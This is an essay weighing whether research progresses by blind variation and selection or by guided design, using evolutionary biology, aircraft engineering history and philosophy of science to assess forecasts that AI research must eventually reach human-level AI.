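# Whether research converges on correct designs by trial and selection, and what that implies for artificial intelligence

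## The claim and the biology behind it

Many philosophers, scientists and engineers compare research with evolution by natural selection. On this view, researchers produce many variants of a theory or a machine, most fail, and other researchers take up the few that work. Evolutionary epistemology, which uses ideas from evolutionary biology to study knowledge, developed around this comparison. Its best-known advocates are the psychologist Donald Campbell, who coined the name in 1974, and the philosopher Karl Popper.

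Some people draw a forecast from the comparison. If research finds the right design for a thing by trying many designs and keeping the best, then a field has only to keep trying, and artificial intelligence (AI) was bound to arrive once enough people worked on it. Written out as a chain, the claim runs:

1. Research on a problem produces many variants.
2. Tests remove the bad ones.
3. What survives comes closer and closer to the correct design.
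4. So a field that keeps working on AI will achieve it.

"Achieve it" here means reaching human-level AI, a system that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though writers differ on how capable it must be to qualify.

Researchers produce many variants, as journals and patent files show, and tests remove some of them. It is less clear that tests remove the bad ones, because they measure a proxy for quality, such as fit to existing data or a benchmark score, and a proxy can be a poor guide. The inference that a surviving variant is nearly correct holds only if a correct design exists, researchers' variants come close to it, and the tests favour those that do. The forecast about AI is a further inference, which also assumes that the work continues for long enough and that people can build the design.

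Brey (2008) describes a family of theories in which biological evolution and technological change are both instances of a more general process, evolution by selection. If those theories are right, results about selection also apply to research, and biology could support the two inferences. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* reports that the philosopher Michael Ruse distinguishes using such a parallel as a heuristic, a loose description that suggests questions, from using it to justify a conclusion. Anyone who forecasts AI from the parallel is using it to justify a conclusion, so the forecast depends partly on what selection can and cannot do in the case biologists understand best.

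### How selection works

Charles Darwin illustrated natural selection with a population of wolves. Some wolves have longer legs and catch more prey, so they starve less often and leave more offspring, which tend to have long legs too. After many generations most of the wolves are long-legged. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced the argument to three conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* sets out: individuals differ, the differences affect how well they survive and reproduce, and parents pass the advantage on. In short, the three conditions are variation, selection and retention.

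People are tempted to apply the three conditions outside biology because none of them mentions genes. The psychologist Henry Plotkin's version, "generate, test, regenerate", doesn't specify what the variants are or how they are passed on. That is convenient for a theory of research, since nobody has found a unit of culture with anything like the fixed alphabet of DNA.

Variation in living things is blind. Mutations are copying errors that arise regardless of what the organism needs. Blind variation need not be random, as long as the variants are produced without prior knowledge of which will work. But researchers often have a reason to expect a variant to succeed, and then the variation is guided. One of the main points in dispute is how much of research is blind.

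Much of selection's power depends on retention, the least glamorous of the three conditions. The biologist Richard Dawkins distinguished one-off selection, which only sorts what is there, from cumulative selection, in which each generation builds on the survivors of the one before. Darwin used the cumulative kind to explain the vertebrate eye. No single lucky mutation could produce an eye, but a patch of light-sensitive tissue can become one through many rounds of selection, each slightly improving what the earlier rounds left. The best reason to take the claim about research seriously is that this process can produce an eye without foresight.

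### A rule for shares

Biologists have a simple equation for how fast a type spreads, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Epistemology* gives it in this form:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

A type's share is the fraction of the population that belongs to it. Its fitness is its growth rate, and mean fitness is the average across types, weighted by their shares. A type's share grows whenever its fitness is above the mean. The fitness of an idea or design depends on how likely people are to pass it on and how likely they are to reject it.

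Suppose that 1% of the laboratories in a field use design A and the other 99% use design B, and that in every round each laboratory using A is copied 1.2 times as often as each one using B. If B has a fitness of 1, A has a fitness of 1.2. Mean fitness is then 0.01 × 1.2 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.002, and A's new share is 0.01 × 1.2 ÷ 1.002, or just under 1.2%, a change hardly anyone would notice. But the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.2 in every round, and the two shares are equal once it has grown 99-fold. Since 1.2²⁵ is about 95 and 1.2²⁶ is about 114, A passes half the field in the 26th round. A has 6% of the field after ten rounds, 28% after twenty and 94% after forty, when the field looks nearly unanimous.

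The equation gives 26 rounds whether or not A is correct. The figure of 1.2 might reflect better results, but it might equally reflect a lower price, the fame of the laboratory that A came from, or the fact that students find A easier to learn.

Because the rule multiplies the old share, a design with a share of zero stays at zero however good it would have been. When fitnesses are fixed, the fittest type present always ends up dominating the population. This is probably the closest that biological theory comes to the claim that research finds the correct design, but it guarantees only that the most copied of the designs people have already thought of will dominate.

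Fitnesses are often not fixed, either. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who adapted population genetics to culture in the 1980s, studied cases in which people prefer to imitate whatever is common. If each design's fitness in the example is multiplied by one plus its share of the field, newcomer A, at 1%, has a fitness of about 1.21, while B, at 99%, has 1.99. A shrinks and disappears, although laboratories would still choose it on its merits. It would need about 36% of the field before it began to gain. The outcome therefore depends on early events as well as on which design is best, which is called path dependence.

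### Landscapes and local peaks

The equation treats designs as a list of rivals. Biologists use the fitness landscape to picture where new designs come from. It is a map on which every possible design is a point, neighbouring points differ by one small change, and height represents how well a design performs. Variation takes small steps in all directions and selection keeps the ones that lead upwards, so the population climbs over time.

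Selection stops at a local peak, a design that no single small change improves. A much higher peak may lie across a valley, but the way there leads through worse designs, which selection removes. If the landscape for some problem has a single peak, climbers who start anywhere finish in the same place, and the claim about research is roughly right for that problem. If there are many peaks, where climbers finish depends a good deal on where they start. How many peaks a problem is likely to have is a separate mathematical question. A researcher who can see or guess that better designs lie across the valley may be able to jump to them, which is one reason it matters so much whether the variation in research is blind or guided.

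### Selection usually produces diversity

The comparison between science and biological selection has a basic difficulty. Philosophers have traditionally described science as a body of knowledge that converges on the truth, but biological selection has no goal, and any progress it makes is local. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Rather than generating convergence, biological evolution produces diversity". Molluscs alone, for example, have between seven and eleven distinct types of eye.

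Selection can even preserve variety within one population. Darwin studied plants that come in two forms, with reproductive organs of different lengths, and argued that the difference helps the plants cross with one another. Neither form drives out the other. In general, when each type does better the rarer it is, the population settles at a mixture. A research field could behave this way too, if the rewards for working on an approach fell as more people worked on it.

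Anyone who cites biological evolution as evidence that research converges is relying on a process that mostly branches. Popper tried to hold both that theories evolve by selection and that they progress towards truth. The philosopher Stephen Toulmin gave up progress towards truth and held that standards of rationality are local and evolve, a conclusion few have accepted.

A defender of the claim could reasonably reply that species diverge largely because they live in different places and in different ways, whereas laboratories working on the same problem all face the same world. The fair comparison would be with separate lineages that face the same problem, and there are many examples of these in nature.

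### Convergent evolution

Convergent evolution occurs when separate lineages arrive at similar solutions from different starting points. The standard example is the camera eye, in which a lens focuses an image onto a light-sensitive sheet, the retina. Vertebrates have camera eyes, and so do squid and octopuses, but the last common ancestor of the two groups had no image-forming eye. Gavriouchkina, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A single-cell atlas of the bobtail squid visual and nervous system*, measured gene activity in 98,537 single cells from a squid, which let them investigate how far the similarity extends.

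Squid and vertebrate eyes share a general plan but little else. Light reaches the squid's light-sensitive cells directly, whereas in vertebrates it first passes through several other layers of cells. The squid's retina has only four cell types, and the squid seems to do in the optic lobes of its brain much of the processing that vertebrates do in the retina. Its lens consists of proteins found only in its own branch of the animal kingdom. The vertebrate arrangement also looks like a local optimum, since reversing the retina would take many changes at once and eyes at the intermediate stages would presumably work less well.

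The two lineages were not wholly independent either. Gavriouchkina and colleagues compared squid cells with those of vertebrates and arthropods and found signs that two types of light-sensitive cell and two populations of neurons may already have been present in the common ancestor. If so, the camera eye evolved twice, but partly from the same inherited cell types. Separate laboratories likewise usually share textbooks and teachers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of laboratories would suggest.

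*Developmental Principles*, a paper on whether development follows general rules, offers three possible explanations for a case like the eye: the convergence may be an illusion, because the genes behind the trait were already there in the ancestor; the same mechanism may have arisen twice; or two different mechanisms may produce much the same result. It dismisses the second as inherently unlikely, which seems too quick. Orgogozo (2015), in *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century*, surveyed known genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts and found that similar traits have often evolved through independent mutations in the same genes. For larger structures, different mechanisms may well be more common. Eyes have evolved at least nine times among the cnidarians, the group that includes jellyfish. Picciani, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Analysis of Convergent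 Jellyfish Eyes Reveals Extensive Differences in Expression*, compared three of these lineages and found that most of the gene activity in the eye-bearing tissue was specific to one lineage.

The usual explanation for convergence is a shared selection pressure. *Repeated evolution and the impact of evolutionary history on adaptation* gives the example of Caribbean *Anolis* lizards, which have repeatedly evolved similar bodies in similar habitats. But a shared pressure is not enough on its own, because if a hundred designs met the need equally well, two lineages would be unlikely to evolve the same one. There must also be few good solutions, or the lineages must start with such similar parts that only a few solutions are within reach.

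The palaeontologist Conway Morris (2024), in *Life’s Solution*, thinks that good solutions are few almost everywhere. The enzyme carbonic anhydrase, which helps cells to combine carbon dioxide with water, has evolved independently at least five times, and he concludes that carbon-based life anywhere in the universe will have it. Stephen Jay Gould, another palaeontologist, held the opposite view. He thought chance shapes evolution so heavily that a replay of the "tape of life" would never come out the same way. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression*, a study of fishes in extreme environments, treats both chance and repetition as well established and examines whether the circumstances in which evolution repeats itself are predictable.

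A list of convergences, however long, does not show how many lineages faced the same problem and solved it differently. The nautilus, a relative of squid and octopuses, still has a pinhole eye with neither lens nor cornea. Five independent origins of one enzyme are good evidence that the chemistry allows few solutions, but much weaker evidence about other kinds of problems. Biology alone cannot settle whether designing an intelligent machine has few solutions.

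### Three senses of convergence

Writers who say that research converges may mean any of three things.

Convergence may mean only that researchers come to hold the same idea, right or wrong. A field in which 94% of laboratories use design A has converged in this sense, whatever the merits of A. A model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms shows that agreement can arise even when there is no correct answer. Senders see which of two states the world is in and send one of two signals. Receivers see only the signal and choose one of two acts, and both score a point when the act suits the state. Two codes work perfectly, and they differ only in which signal goes with which state, so neither is the correct one. In simulations where the more successful strategies spread, nearly every population still ended up dominated by one code or the other.

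They may mean convergence on a working design, in which separate efforts settle on the same or similar designs, as happened with camera eyes. This is a stronger claim than agreement, because the design has to work and the efforts have to be separate, so a hundred laboratories that copied one original count as a single trial.

Or they may mean convergence on truth, with successive theories describing the world more accurately. A design can work without any such theory, as a squid's eye does. Evolutionary epistemologists disagree about whether this kind of success involves anything like truth. Some hold that an organism's build represents its surroundings, so we can learn about the world by studying the organism. Franz Wuketits rejects that view. He argues that survival shows only that an organism copes with its own world, and that it is pointless to ask whose view of the world is more accurate.

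The forecast about AI requires less than any of these. A field achieves human-level AI as soon as one group builds a working system, even if every rival group prefers a different design and nobody has a true theory of intelligence. But some working design must be within reach of the search, and agreement among researchers is not evidence that one is.

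## The case that research works by blind variation and selection

How researchers come up with things to try partly determines what their field can find. In a 1960 article on creative thought, Donald Campbell argued that researchers, however much they know, must at some point try things blindly. He developed the argument in a long 1974 essay on Popper, who had independently reached similar conclusions. Later writers applied these ideas to the social side of science and to machines.

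### Campbell's argument

Suppose an engineer wants an aeroplane wing with less drag than any now flying. If she can work out the right shape from what people already know, she is using old knowledge rather than gaining any. Otherwise, she has to try shapes without knowing which will work. The way air flows determines which shapes, if any, succeed, but she had no better reason beforehand to try those than to try the failures. Campbell's last paper, published posthumously in *Evolution and Cognition* (1997), reprints his original wording of this point: "the successful explorations were in origin as blind as those which failed".

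Campbell concluded that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention. He knew that people rarely search so crudely, because shortcuts such as eyesight, memory and theory spare them most of the trials. But he held that people and their ancestors acquired these shortcuts through earlier blind trials, and that each shortcut still involves blind trials that take less effort.

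Ed Constant, a historian of technology, restates the argument in the same issue of *Evolution and Cognition*. He argues that if a new idea did not begin with a blind trial, its author either foresaw that it would work or learned of it by supernatural revelation. Foresight can only come from knowledge that someone already had, so the idea was not wholly new. Bickhard and Campbell (2003), in *Variations in Variation and Selection*, argue more generally that a thing can come to fit a requirement by luck, by guidance, or by selection, which removes whatever does not fit. Luck cannot explain why things fit regularly, and an explanation by guidance must also explain how the guide came to be right. They therefore trace every regular fit to selection.

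One objection is that the argument is true by definition, if "new knowledge" just means knowledge that nobody could have foreseen. Cziko (1995), in *Universal Selection Theory*, largely supports Campbell but accepts that some of Campbell's wording invites this objection. He replies that the broader claim, that all fit comes from selection, could be false, and he gives cases that seem to contradict it. For example, a locksmith can push a blank key into a lock and use the marks the lock leaves to cut a key that fits, without making any failed keys. Cziko concludes that Campbell goes too far if he means that every process that now produces fit works by selection, but is right that such processes first arise through selection, since somebody had to discover the locksmith's method.

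Campbell's argument shows that some ignorance remains wherever people learn something new, but not how much. By this argument, an engineer is blind whether theory has narrowed a thousand shapes to two or ruled out none, although the engineer will succeed within two trials in the first case and need about 500 on average in the second. How much researchers know when they choose what to try is an empirical question. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, offers a formula that treats blindness as a matter of degree.

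### Blind does not mean random

Cziko gives the example of a thief who needs the four-digit code for a stolen bank card. He can start at 0000 and work upwards. Each trial is blind, even though the order is not random, because he has no reason to think one code more likely than another. On average he needs about 5,000 trials. If the machine signalled each correct digit as he entered it, he could keep the digits he had right and would need at most 40 trials, ten for each digit. His guesses would be just as blind as before, so the whole reduction would come from retaining correct digits.

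The aeronautical engineer Walter Vincenti applied Campbell's ideas to the history of aircraft in *What Engineers Know and How They Know It* (1990). He compares the researcher to a blind man walking down an unfamiliar street with a cane. The man has a purpose and uses his intelligence, but he finds out where things are by tapping them.

The word "blind" has caused trouble. Campbell later tried "unjustified" instead, but it never caught on. Simonton, a psychologist who has defended the theory more often than anyone, admits that he made matters worse by equating blind variation with random variation and by calling the theory Darwinian. Campbell's 1960 article did neither. It drew a parallel between trial and error and natural selection, but credited the parallel to writers after Darwin and did not cite Darwin himself. Simonton shows that a theory of this kind doesn't need Darwin by pointing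 to Alexander Bain, a Scottish philosopher who published one in 1855, four years before *On the Origin of Species*.

Campbell was not consistent about this. In a later article in *Zygon*, he called his theory of biological and social evolution "hard-line neo-Darwinian". By the end of his life he preferred the name "selection theory" and treated biological evolution as one example among several. Another is the immune system, which produces many different antibodies and then multiplies the ones that happen to bind to an invader.

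However, a defender who says that the theory does not rest on biology can rely less on biological examples to support it. The vertebrate eye shows what selection can do with genes over hundreds of millions of years, but it is weaker evidence of what selection can do with ideas.

### Trials that stand in for other trials

Campbell proposed what he called a nested hierarchy of vicarious selection to explain how blind trials could add up to something that looks like expert design. People replace a demanding trial with an easier one, and use knowledge from earlier trials to choose a good substitute.

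The engineer tests a small model of each wing shape in a wind tunnel, where a bad shape wastes only some wood and an afternoon. Building every wing at full size and having someone fly it would be the most dangerous form of blind variation, since a bad wing can kill the pilot.

The tunnel is a useful substitute only if models that do well in it become wings that do well in the sky, and people had to learn how to bring that about. Until about 1917 designers favoured thin wings, partly because small models in slow tunnels made thick wings look worse than they are at full size. Air flows round a model as it flows round the real wing only if the two have the same Reynolds number:

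Reynolds number = speed × length × air density ÷ viscosity

A tenth-size model in ordinary air therefore needs ten times the speed. If the aeroplane flies at 60 metres per second, the air in the tunnel would have to move at 600, well above the speed of sound, where air behaves differently. In the early 1920s engineers at the Langley laboratory in Virginia avoided this problem by compressing the air in the tunnel, so that its greater density made up for the model's small size. The wind tunnel was itself a design that people varied and tested, and an engineer who uses one today benefits from those trials without repeating them.

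An engineer can also build fewer models by calculating first and rejecting the shapes that fail on paper. Vincenti, who ran a supersonic wind tunnel in the 1940s, writes in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design* that aeronautical engineers use theories to design aircraft on paper much as they use wind tunnels to design them by experiment. On Campbell's account, engineers can trust the equations because the equations survived earlier tests.

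Before calculating anything, a wing designer imagines shapes, compares them with wings she remembers and drops most of them. Campbell thought that these imagined trials were also blind. He relied on the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who reported that ideas seemed to combine at random unconsciously and that only the promising combinations came to mind. Constant, though sympathetic, concedes that such introspection is suspect evidence.

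All of this depends on eyesight. The engineer can watch smoke curl off the model because natural selection shaped her ancestors' eyes, and sight also lets her find objects without bumping into them. Campbell compared vision to radar. A ship's radar sends out pulses in every direction without information about where the rocks are, and only the pulses that hit something come back, so the ship can detect rocks without running into them. His 1974 essay set out ten levels of variation and selection, from single-celled animals that move about until conditions improve, through habit, sight, memory, imitation and language, to science.

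Suppose the engineer thinks of 1,000 shapes. She rejects 800 from memory, 180 on paper and 19 in the wind tunnel, and builds the last one. Campbell would count 999 failures, nearly all of which took little time or money. Anyone who sees only the finished aeroplane will miss them and think she got it right first time.

This is an ingenious reply to the objection that researchers plainly know what they are doing, but it concedes a good deal. Heylighen (1995) writes in *Evolutionary Epistemology*, a short and friendly summary of Campbell's ideas, that trials no longer need to be blind once stored knowledge can screen them. People who think that research is guided could accept that. Much of their disagreement with Campbell is about where the guidance came from and how much is left to chance after people have used it.

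### Popper's conjectures and refutations

Popper applied selection to theories. In a passage that Cziko quotes, he wrote, "From the amoeba to Einstein, the growth of knowledge is always the same", meaning that both try out solutions and eliminate the ones that fail. In science, the trials are conjectures, which can be as bold as the scientist likes, and refutation eliminates the ones that fail. An amoeba dies of its mistakes, whereas Einstein looked for his and could abandon a failed theory without dying himself.

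Popper emphasised refutation because tests can eliminate a general theory but can never prove one. Take the theory that thick wings always have more drag than thin ones. However many tests agree with it, the next thick wing may be an exception, but a single thick wing with less drag than a thin one shows that the theory is false. If no possible result would count against a theory, selection cannot act on it, and Popper did not regard it as scientific.

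In practice, refutation is less clear-cut. The small wind tunnels seemed to show that thick wings performed poorly, but the tests were faulty. A researcher whose theory fails a test can always blame the equipment, and is sometimes right. Popper knew this and thought scientists should refuse to rescue theories with convenient excuses, so good selection depends partly on how scientists choose to behave.

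A theory's survival shows only that it has passed its tests so far. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen later explained the success of science by this kind of survival, without appealing to truth. Popper, however, held that a theory is true if it corresponds to the facts, and that scientists should aim at truth even though they can never be sure they have reached it, just as a climber in cloud may be standing on the summit without knowing it.

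To make sense of progress towards truth, Popper needed to say when one false theory is closer to it than another. He proposed that theory B is closer than theory A if B has all of A's true consequences and no false ones that A lacks, and improves on A in at least one of these respects. In 1974 David Miller and Pavel Tichý independently proved that, on this definition, no false theory can be closer to the truth than another. Popper could still hold that truth was the aim, but he no longer had an account of what getting closer to it means.

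### Hull on credit, Toulmin on evolution without a goal

Popper's picture needs people willing to test theories, including their own, and to report the results honestly. David Hull, a philosopher of biology who spent years following feuds among taxonomists, explained in *Science as a Process* (1988) why ambitious people might do this.

Hull described selection in terms general enough to cover both genes and ideas. A replicator, such as a gene, is anything that passes on its structure through copying. An interactor, such as an animal, deals with its surroundings as a unit, and its success or failure affects which replicators spread. A lineage is the line of descent that results. In science, the replicators are beliefs, methods and problems, which people copy from papers into textbooks and from textbooks into students' heads. The interactors are mainly scientists. When an engineer succeeds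 with thick wings, other engineers copy the idea, and a lineage of thick-winged aircraft follows.

In Hull's account, the mechanism is credit and checking. Scientists want credit, and they get it when other scientists use their work. Those who build on a result suffer if it is wrong, so they have a selfish reason to check the results that matter to them. This explains why scientists punish fabrication, which harms everyone who relies on the data, more severely than plagiarism, which harms the person whose work was stolen.

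Campbell admired this account of honesty but did not think Hull had derived it from biology. Hull had also compared cooperation within a research group to cooperation among relatives who share genes, and the biologist John Maynard Smith objected that the comparison would explain the loyalty of a religious sect just as well. Campbell had independently made the same point, thinking of his own relatives' churches in Appalachia, where beliefs also vary, spread and form lineages. He held that a selection story supports a scientific belief only to the extent that reality plausibly helped select that belief over its rivals. This condition is sensible, but whether a given field meets it has to be shown.

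Toulmin, who gave up truth as an aim, described a scientific discipline in *Human Understanding* (1972) as a population of concepts. Researchers keep proposing new concepts and retain those that deal best with the discipline's current problems. What counts as an improvement changes with the problems and the standards. The designers of 1910 wanted a wing that would lift the aircraft reliably, and later designers cared more about drag and fuel, so the later wings are not better attempts at the earlier goal. Toulmin also did not insist that variation be blind. He thought that in science, unlike biology, the people who produce the variants often consider how others will judge them.

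He also used the Romance languages as an example of this kind of evolution, and Campbell objected. Portuguese and Romanian descend from the same language, but Portuguese is in no way adapted to Portugal. Campbell remarked that Romanian would do just as well there, with a dozen or so borrowed words for cork gathering. Anyone who wants to show that a field is improving, and not just changing, needs some requirement, such as low drag, that its designs meet better than they used to.

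### From theories to machines

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for promoting nanotechnology, extended the view from theories to technology in "The Principles of Change", the second chapter of *Engines of Creation* (1986). He begins with crystals, which form as molecules jostle in a liquid. Those that happen to settle in a stable position stay there, so an orderly pattern builds up without anyone arranging it. He then turns to RNA molecules that multiply in test tubes, where the fastest copiers take over, and finally to organisms and technology. A machine need not reproduce itself to evolve, because people copy the devices and methods that work for them and abandon the others.

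Drexler accepted that engineers plan ahead, but he treated design as a further round of variation and selection, which they carry out in their heads and on paper. His epigraph comes from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, who described design as generating alternatives and testing them against requirements. This description is very close to Campbell's hierarchy. Later in the book, Drexler used the same principles to forecast AI.

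Brey discusses three later evolutionary theories of technology, by George Basalla, Joel Mokyr and Robert Aunger, and asks how far each is truly evolutionary. Drexler himself came to argue, as Futurismic's *intelligent design* reports, that natural selection could never produce some of the machines that people can design. An evolving organism must keep working, and stay competitive, after each small change, and its parts do not change in step. An engineer can change ten parts together and tolerate a hundred useless versions on paper. She can cross a valley in the fitness landscape because no full-size machine has to survive there. If Drexler is right, selection among substitutes such as paper designs can reach designs closed to natural selection, and the record of biology is a poor guide to the limits of research.

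### Failure, and improvement without understanding

If research works by blind variation and selection, failures should greatly outnumber successes wherever people are learning something new. This is hard to check because most of the engineer's 999 failures happened in her head or her notebook, and few historians would find any trace of them. Campbell's theory is therefore compatible with a low failure rate among finished aircraft. A researcher who kept solving unfamiliar problems without rejecting anything at any stage would be evidence against it, but it is hard to see how anyone could show that such a researcher existed.

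People should also be able to improve a design without understanding why it works, since selection requires only that they can tell better from worse. In the 1930s, for example, theorists could not calculate the drag of a practical wing section, according to Vincenti's book, so engineers measured it in wind tunnels and developed better sections largely by experiment.

Campbell's example was a fruit tree in New England. The tree blossoms by rules based on temperature and day length that survived selection while many others were eliminated. These rules are simpler than the seasons, so in some years a late frost destroys the whole crop. Engineers who select by results face a similar risk when conditions change. Wing sections that had done well in low-speed wind tunnels caused problems in the late 1930s and 1940s, when aircraft in steep dives approached the speed of sound.

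## The case that research is guided design

Campbell accepted that researchers use what they already know to choose most of what they try. People who regard research as guided design think this knowledge is the main reason research succeeds, and that tests mostly correct ideas researchers already had good reasons to try. They dispute all three parts of the comparison with evolution (variation, selection and retention), and some of their best evidence comes from how engineers work.

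### How theories differ from genes

The philosopher Paul Thagard (1980) argued in *Against Evolutionary Epistemology* that the growth of science resembles the evolution of species only superficially. Scientists build theories on purpose to solve problems, whereas mutation has no purpose. Much of this work is abduction, or reasoning from a puzzling fact to a possible explanation. In the 1840s, for example, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it and calculated that planet's position. In 1846 the Berlin observatory found Neptune within one degree of the place he gave. A circle of that radius covers about one part in 13,000 of the sky, so his calculation left the observatory very little of the sky to search.

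Thagard also thought that selection works differently in science. A thick coat helps an animal in one place and harms it in another, but scientists judge theories by general criteria, such as how much a theory explains. Because they keep applying the same criteria, theories improve by those criteria. Scientists then pass on the successful theories through highly organised communities. A journal can reach every specialist in a field within weeks, whereas genes spread only through reproduction.

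If Thagard is right that scientists everywhere select theories by the same criteria, the fact that biological evolution branches is poor evidence that research does too. Toulmin would have denied that the criteria stay the same. Even if they do, they would lead scientists to agree whether or not they favour true theories.

Campbell's side can reply by pointing to Le Verrier's later career. Mercury also strayed from its calculated path, and in 1859 Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, which astronomers named Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and physicists now explain Mercury's motion by general relativity. Le Verrier reasoned the same way both times and could not have known beforehand which guess would succeed. His knowledge gave him much better odds than a blind search, but someone still had to test his predictions by looking through a telescope.

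### Where good guesses come from

The philosophers Edward Stein and Peter Lipton defended Campbell's side in *Where Guesses Come From* (1989). They agreed with him about where researchers' guides come from, and also argued that research is blinder than it looks.

They illustrate hidden blindness with a confidence trick that the philosopher Daniel Dennett described. A swindler writes to 1,600 gamblers, telling half that a team will win its next match and half that it will lose. He drops everyone who got the wrong prediction and repeats the trick with the rest. After five matches, 50 people have received five correct predictions and may well pay for a sixth. A scientist's success can mislead in the same way if she has forgotten her bad ideas or was never conscious of them. She may also have made a lucky guess and invented respectable reasons for it afterwards.

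Stein and Lipton admit that this is not enough. They say it would be wild to suppose that Kepler found his laws of planetary motion by a single lucky guess. Biologists face a similar difficulty in explaining wings, which involve too many genes to have arisen from one set of simultaneous mutations. The biologists' answer is preadaptation, in which an organ that evolved for one use later serves another. Half a wing is useless for flying, but it may have helped its owner trap insects.

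The equivalent in research is a heuristic, which Stein and Lipton define as anything that restricts what a researcher tries. A chemist puzzled by one compound first tries explanations that worked for similar compounds. A physicist whose hypothesis fails usually changes it as little as the data allow. Researchers may have used earlier heuristics to choose these, but Stein and Lipton argue that the series must start somewhere, and that every heuristic people have acquired ultimately rests on a blind guess.

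Stein and Lipton leave out innate heuristics. Campbell traced these to natural selection, but Stein and Lipton think this makes the theory trivial, because even creatures born with all their beliefs would then count as blind searchers. Their own version would be false if all heuristics were innate, but they consider this unlikely because heuristics differ from field to field and change much faster than genes.

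Stein and Lipton quote Thagard's earlier remark that "theories have people trying to make them better". They reply that a scientist's wish to solve a problem either has no effect on what she tries or narrows her options. If it narrows them, the wish is a heuristic, and they can account for it like any other. But this reply depends largely on how they define "heuristic". If every kind of skill counts as one, no amount of acquired skill could be evidence against their view. Also, a heuristic's origin in blind trials doesn't make its present use blind, just as a traveller can find her way with a map even if explorers drew it by wandering blindly.

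Their better point is that saying a designer had a wing's shape in mind is true but doesn't tell us much about why the shape is so good, because it leaves out how she came to think of it. People who regard research as guided need to explain where the guidance came from, and Campbell at least offered an explanation.

### Ideas that change in people's minds

The cognitive scientist Christophe Heintz, in *Updating Evolutionary Epistemology*, argues that Campbell was wrong about how people think. Variation is blind only if the causes that produce variants are separate from the causes that make them succeed. Mutation meets this condition, because a copying error in a wolf's DNA has nothing to do with catching prey. In science, Heintz argues, much the same mental processes are at work in both. A researcher develops an idea from her background knowledge, and her colleagues find it easy to understand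 and use because they share that knowledge. His example is the calculus, which Newton devised to solve problems in mechanics and which succeeded partly because it solved them. (Newton's early work was also about tangents and areas, but the example does not depend on mechanics being his only motive.)

This objection applies better to some selection theories than to others. It is a problem for Hull's account, in which scientists do the selecting, because a new idea and its reception by colleagues both depend on shared knowledge. But that knowledge does not determine how air behaves, so a wing that every engineer of the day finds natural and convincing may still fail to lift.

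Heintz also doubts that blind trials are basic to thought. Campbell relied on scientists' stories about sudden inspiration, but the human brain evolved among hunters and gatherers who often had to decide quickly and with little effort. An animal that went through thousands of random ideas before avoiding a predator would not have survived long. Campbell's shortcuts would let it skip most of those trials, but according to Heintz, cognitive psychologists have found little evidence of blind trials within the shortcuts themselves.

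Heintz objects to retention because scientists seldom copy an idea exactly. Each reader of a paper builds her own version of the idea, fits it to her own problem and explains it in her own way. These versions still stay similar, which Heintz attributes to education, social feedback and the way human minds work. Researchers could therefore come to agree because their training pushed every version towards the same form, even if nobody had tested and removed the alternatives. Heintz keeps evolutionary epistemology's attention to how ideas spread through a population, and its requirement that theories of science fit what biologists know about the mind.

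The psychologist Liane Gabora goes further and denies that natural selection explains cultural change at all. Gabora (2011), in *Five Clarifications about Cultural Evolution*, starts with biology, where a rat that loses its tail does not have tailless young. Organisms read their DNA to build a body but copy it unread for their offspring, so changes to the body are mostly lost. Darwin explained how change can still accumulate, through selection among inherited differences. Ideas have no such protected copy, so someone who improves an idea and repeats it passes on the improvement. Gabora argues that every cultural trait is acquired, and that acquired change is so much faster that it swamps the effect of selection.

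Her example in *The Creative Process of Cultural Evolution* (2018) is a cup with a handle. If one pottery in a hundred makes such cups, and the design spreads as design A did among the laboratories, it reaches just under 1.2% of the trade after one round. But if half the other potters see a handle and add one to their own cups, the share rises to over 50% in the same round, and selection among potteries accounts for about a fifth of a percentage point of that rise.

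A selectionist can answer that the potters selected handles. If an idea's fitness is how readily people pass it on, handles were extremely fit, and the example shows only that we should count handles rather than potteries. That seems right for plain copying, but it is less convincing when a potter thinks about the handle and improves it before anyone else sees it, because no rival design has lost. Campbell would say that the potter imagined worse handles and rejected them, but the evidence for that is weak.

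Gabora argues more generally that the less randomly variants are produced, the less selection explains the result. Suppose one in a hundred possible wing shapes would work, but nine in ten of the shapes an expert draws do. The expert's knowledge has raised the success rate from 1% to 90%, and tests only have to remove the remaining 10%. As an alternative to selection, Gabora proposes "communal exchange", in which people share pieces of what they know and each person reworks them to fit with the rest of what they know. Her claim that natural selection explains change only when acquired change is negligible is probably too strong, since both can act on the same ideas. But her argument is a reason to ask how much each contributes.

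### What a designer can do that natural selection cannot

An engineer who fits a more powerful engine to an aeroplane may also need a stronger mounting, a larger propeller and longer landing gear, so that the propeller clears the ground. Any one of these changes alone makes the aeroplane worse. If a lineage of animals needed four changes like that, and each arose by mutation once in a thousand births, all four would occur together once in a trillion births. The changes could not accumulate one at a time, because selection would remove each as it appeared. The engineer can make all four changes at once because she knows how the parts depend on one another.

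Drexler's contrast between evolved and designed systems rests on this difference. In his paper *Biological and Nanomechanical Systems: Contrasts in Evolutionary Capacity*, he adds that the need to survive uncoordinated changes has shaped how organisms are organised and how they develop. When a mutation lengthens a leg bone, for instance, the muscles and blood vessels grow to fit, which metal parts do not do. The blog Futurismic, which reprints Drexler's summary, adds that a brain can keep working after losing some of its parts, while a computer's processor cannot.

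*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that could build copies of themselves, treats this fragility as an advantage, because a machine that breaks with nearly every small change cannot evolve into something its makers did not intend. The survey quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's observation that human designs tend to leap across large areas of the space of possible designs and contain precise patterns that break easily.

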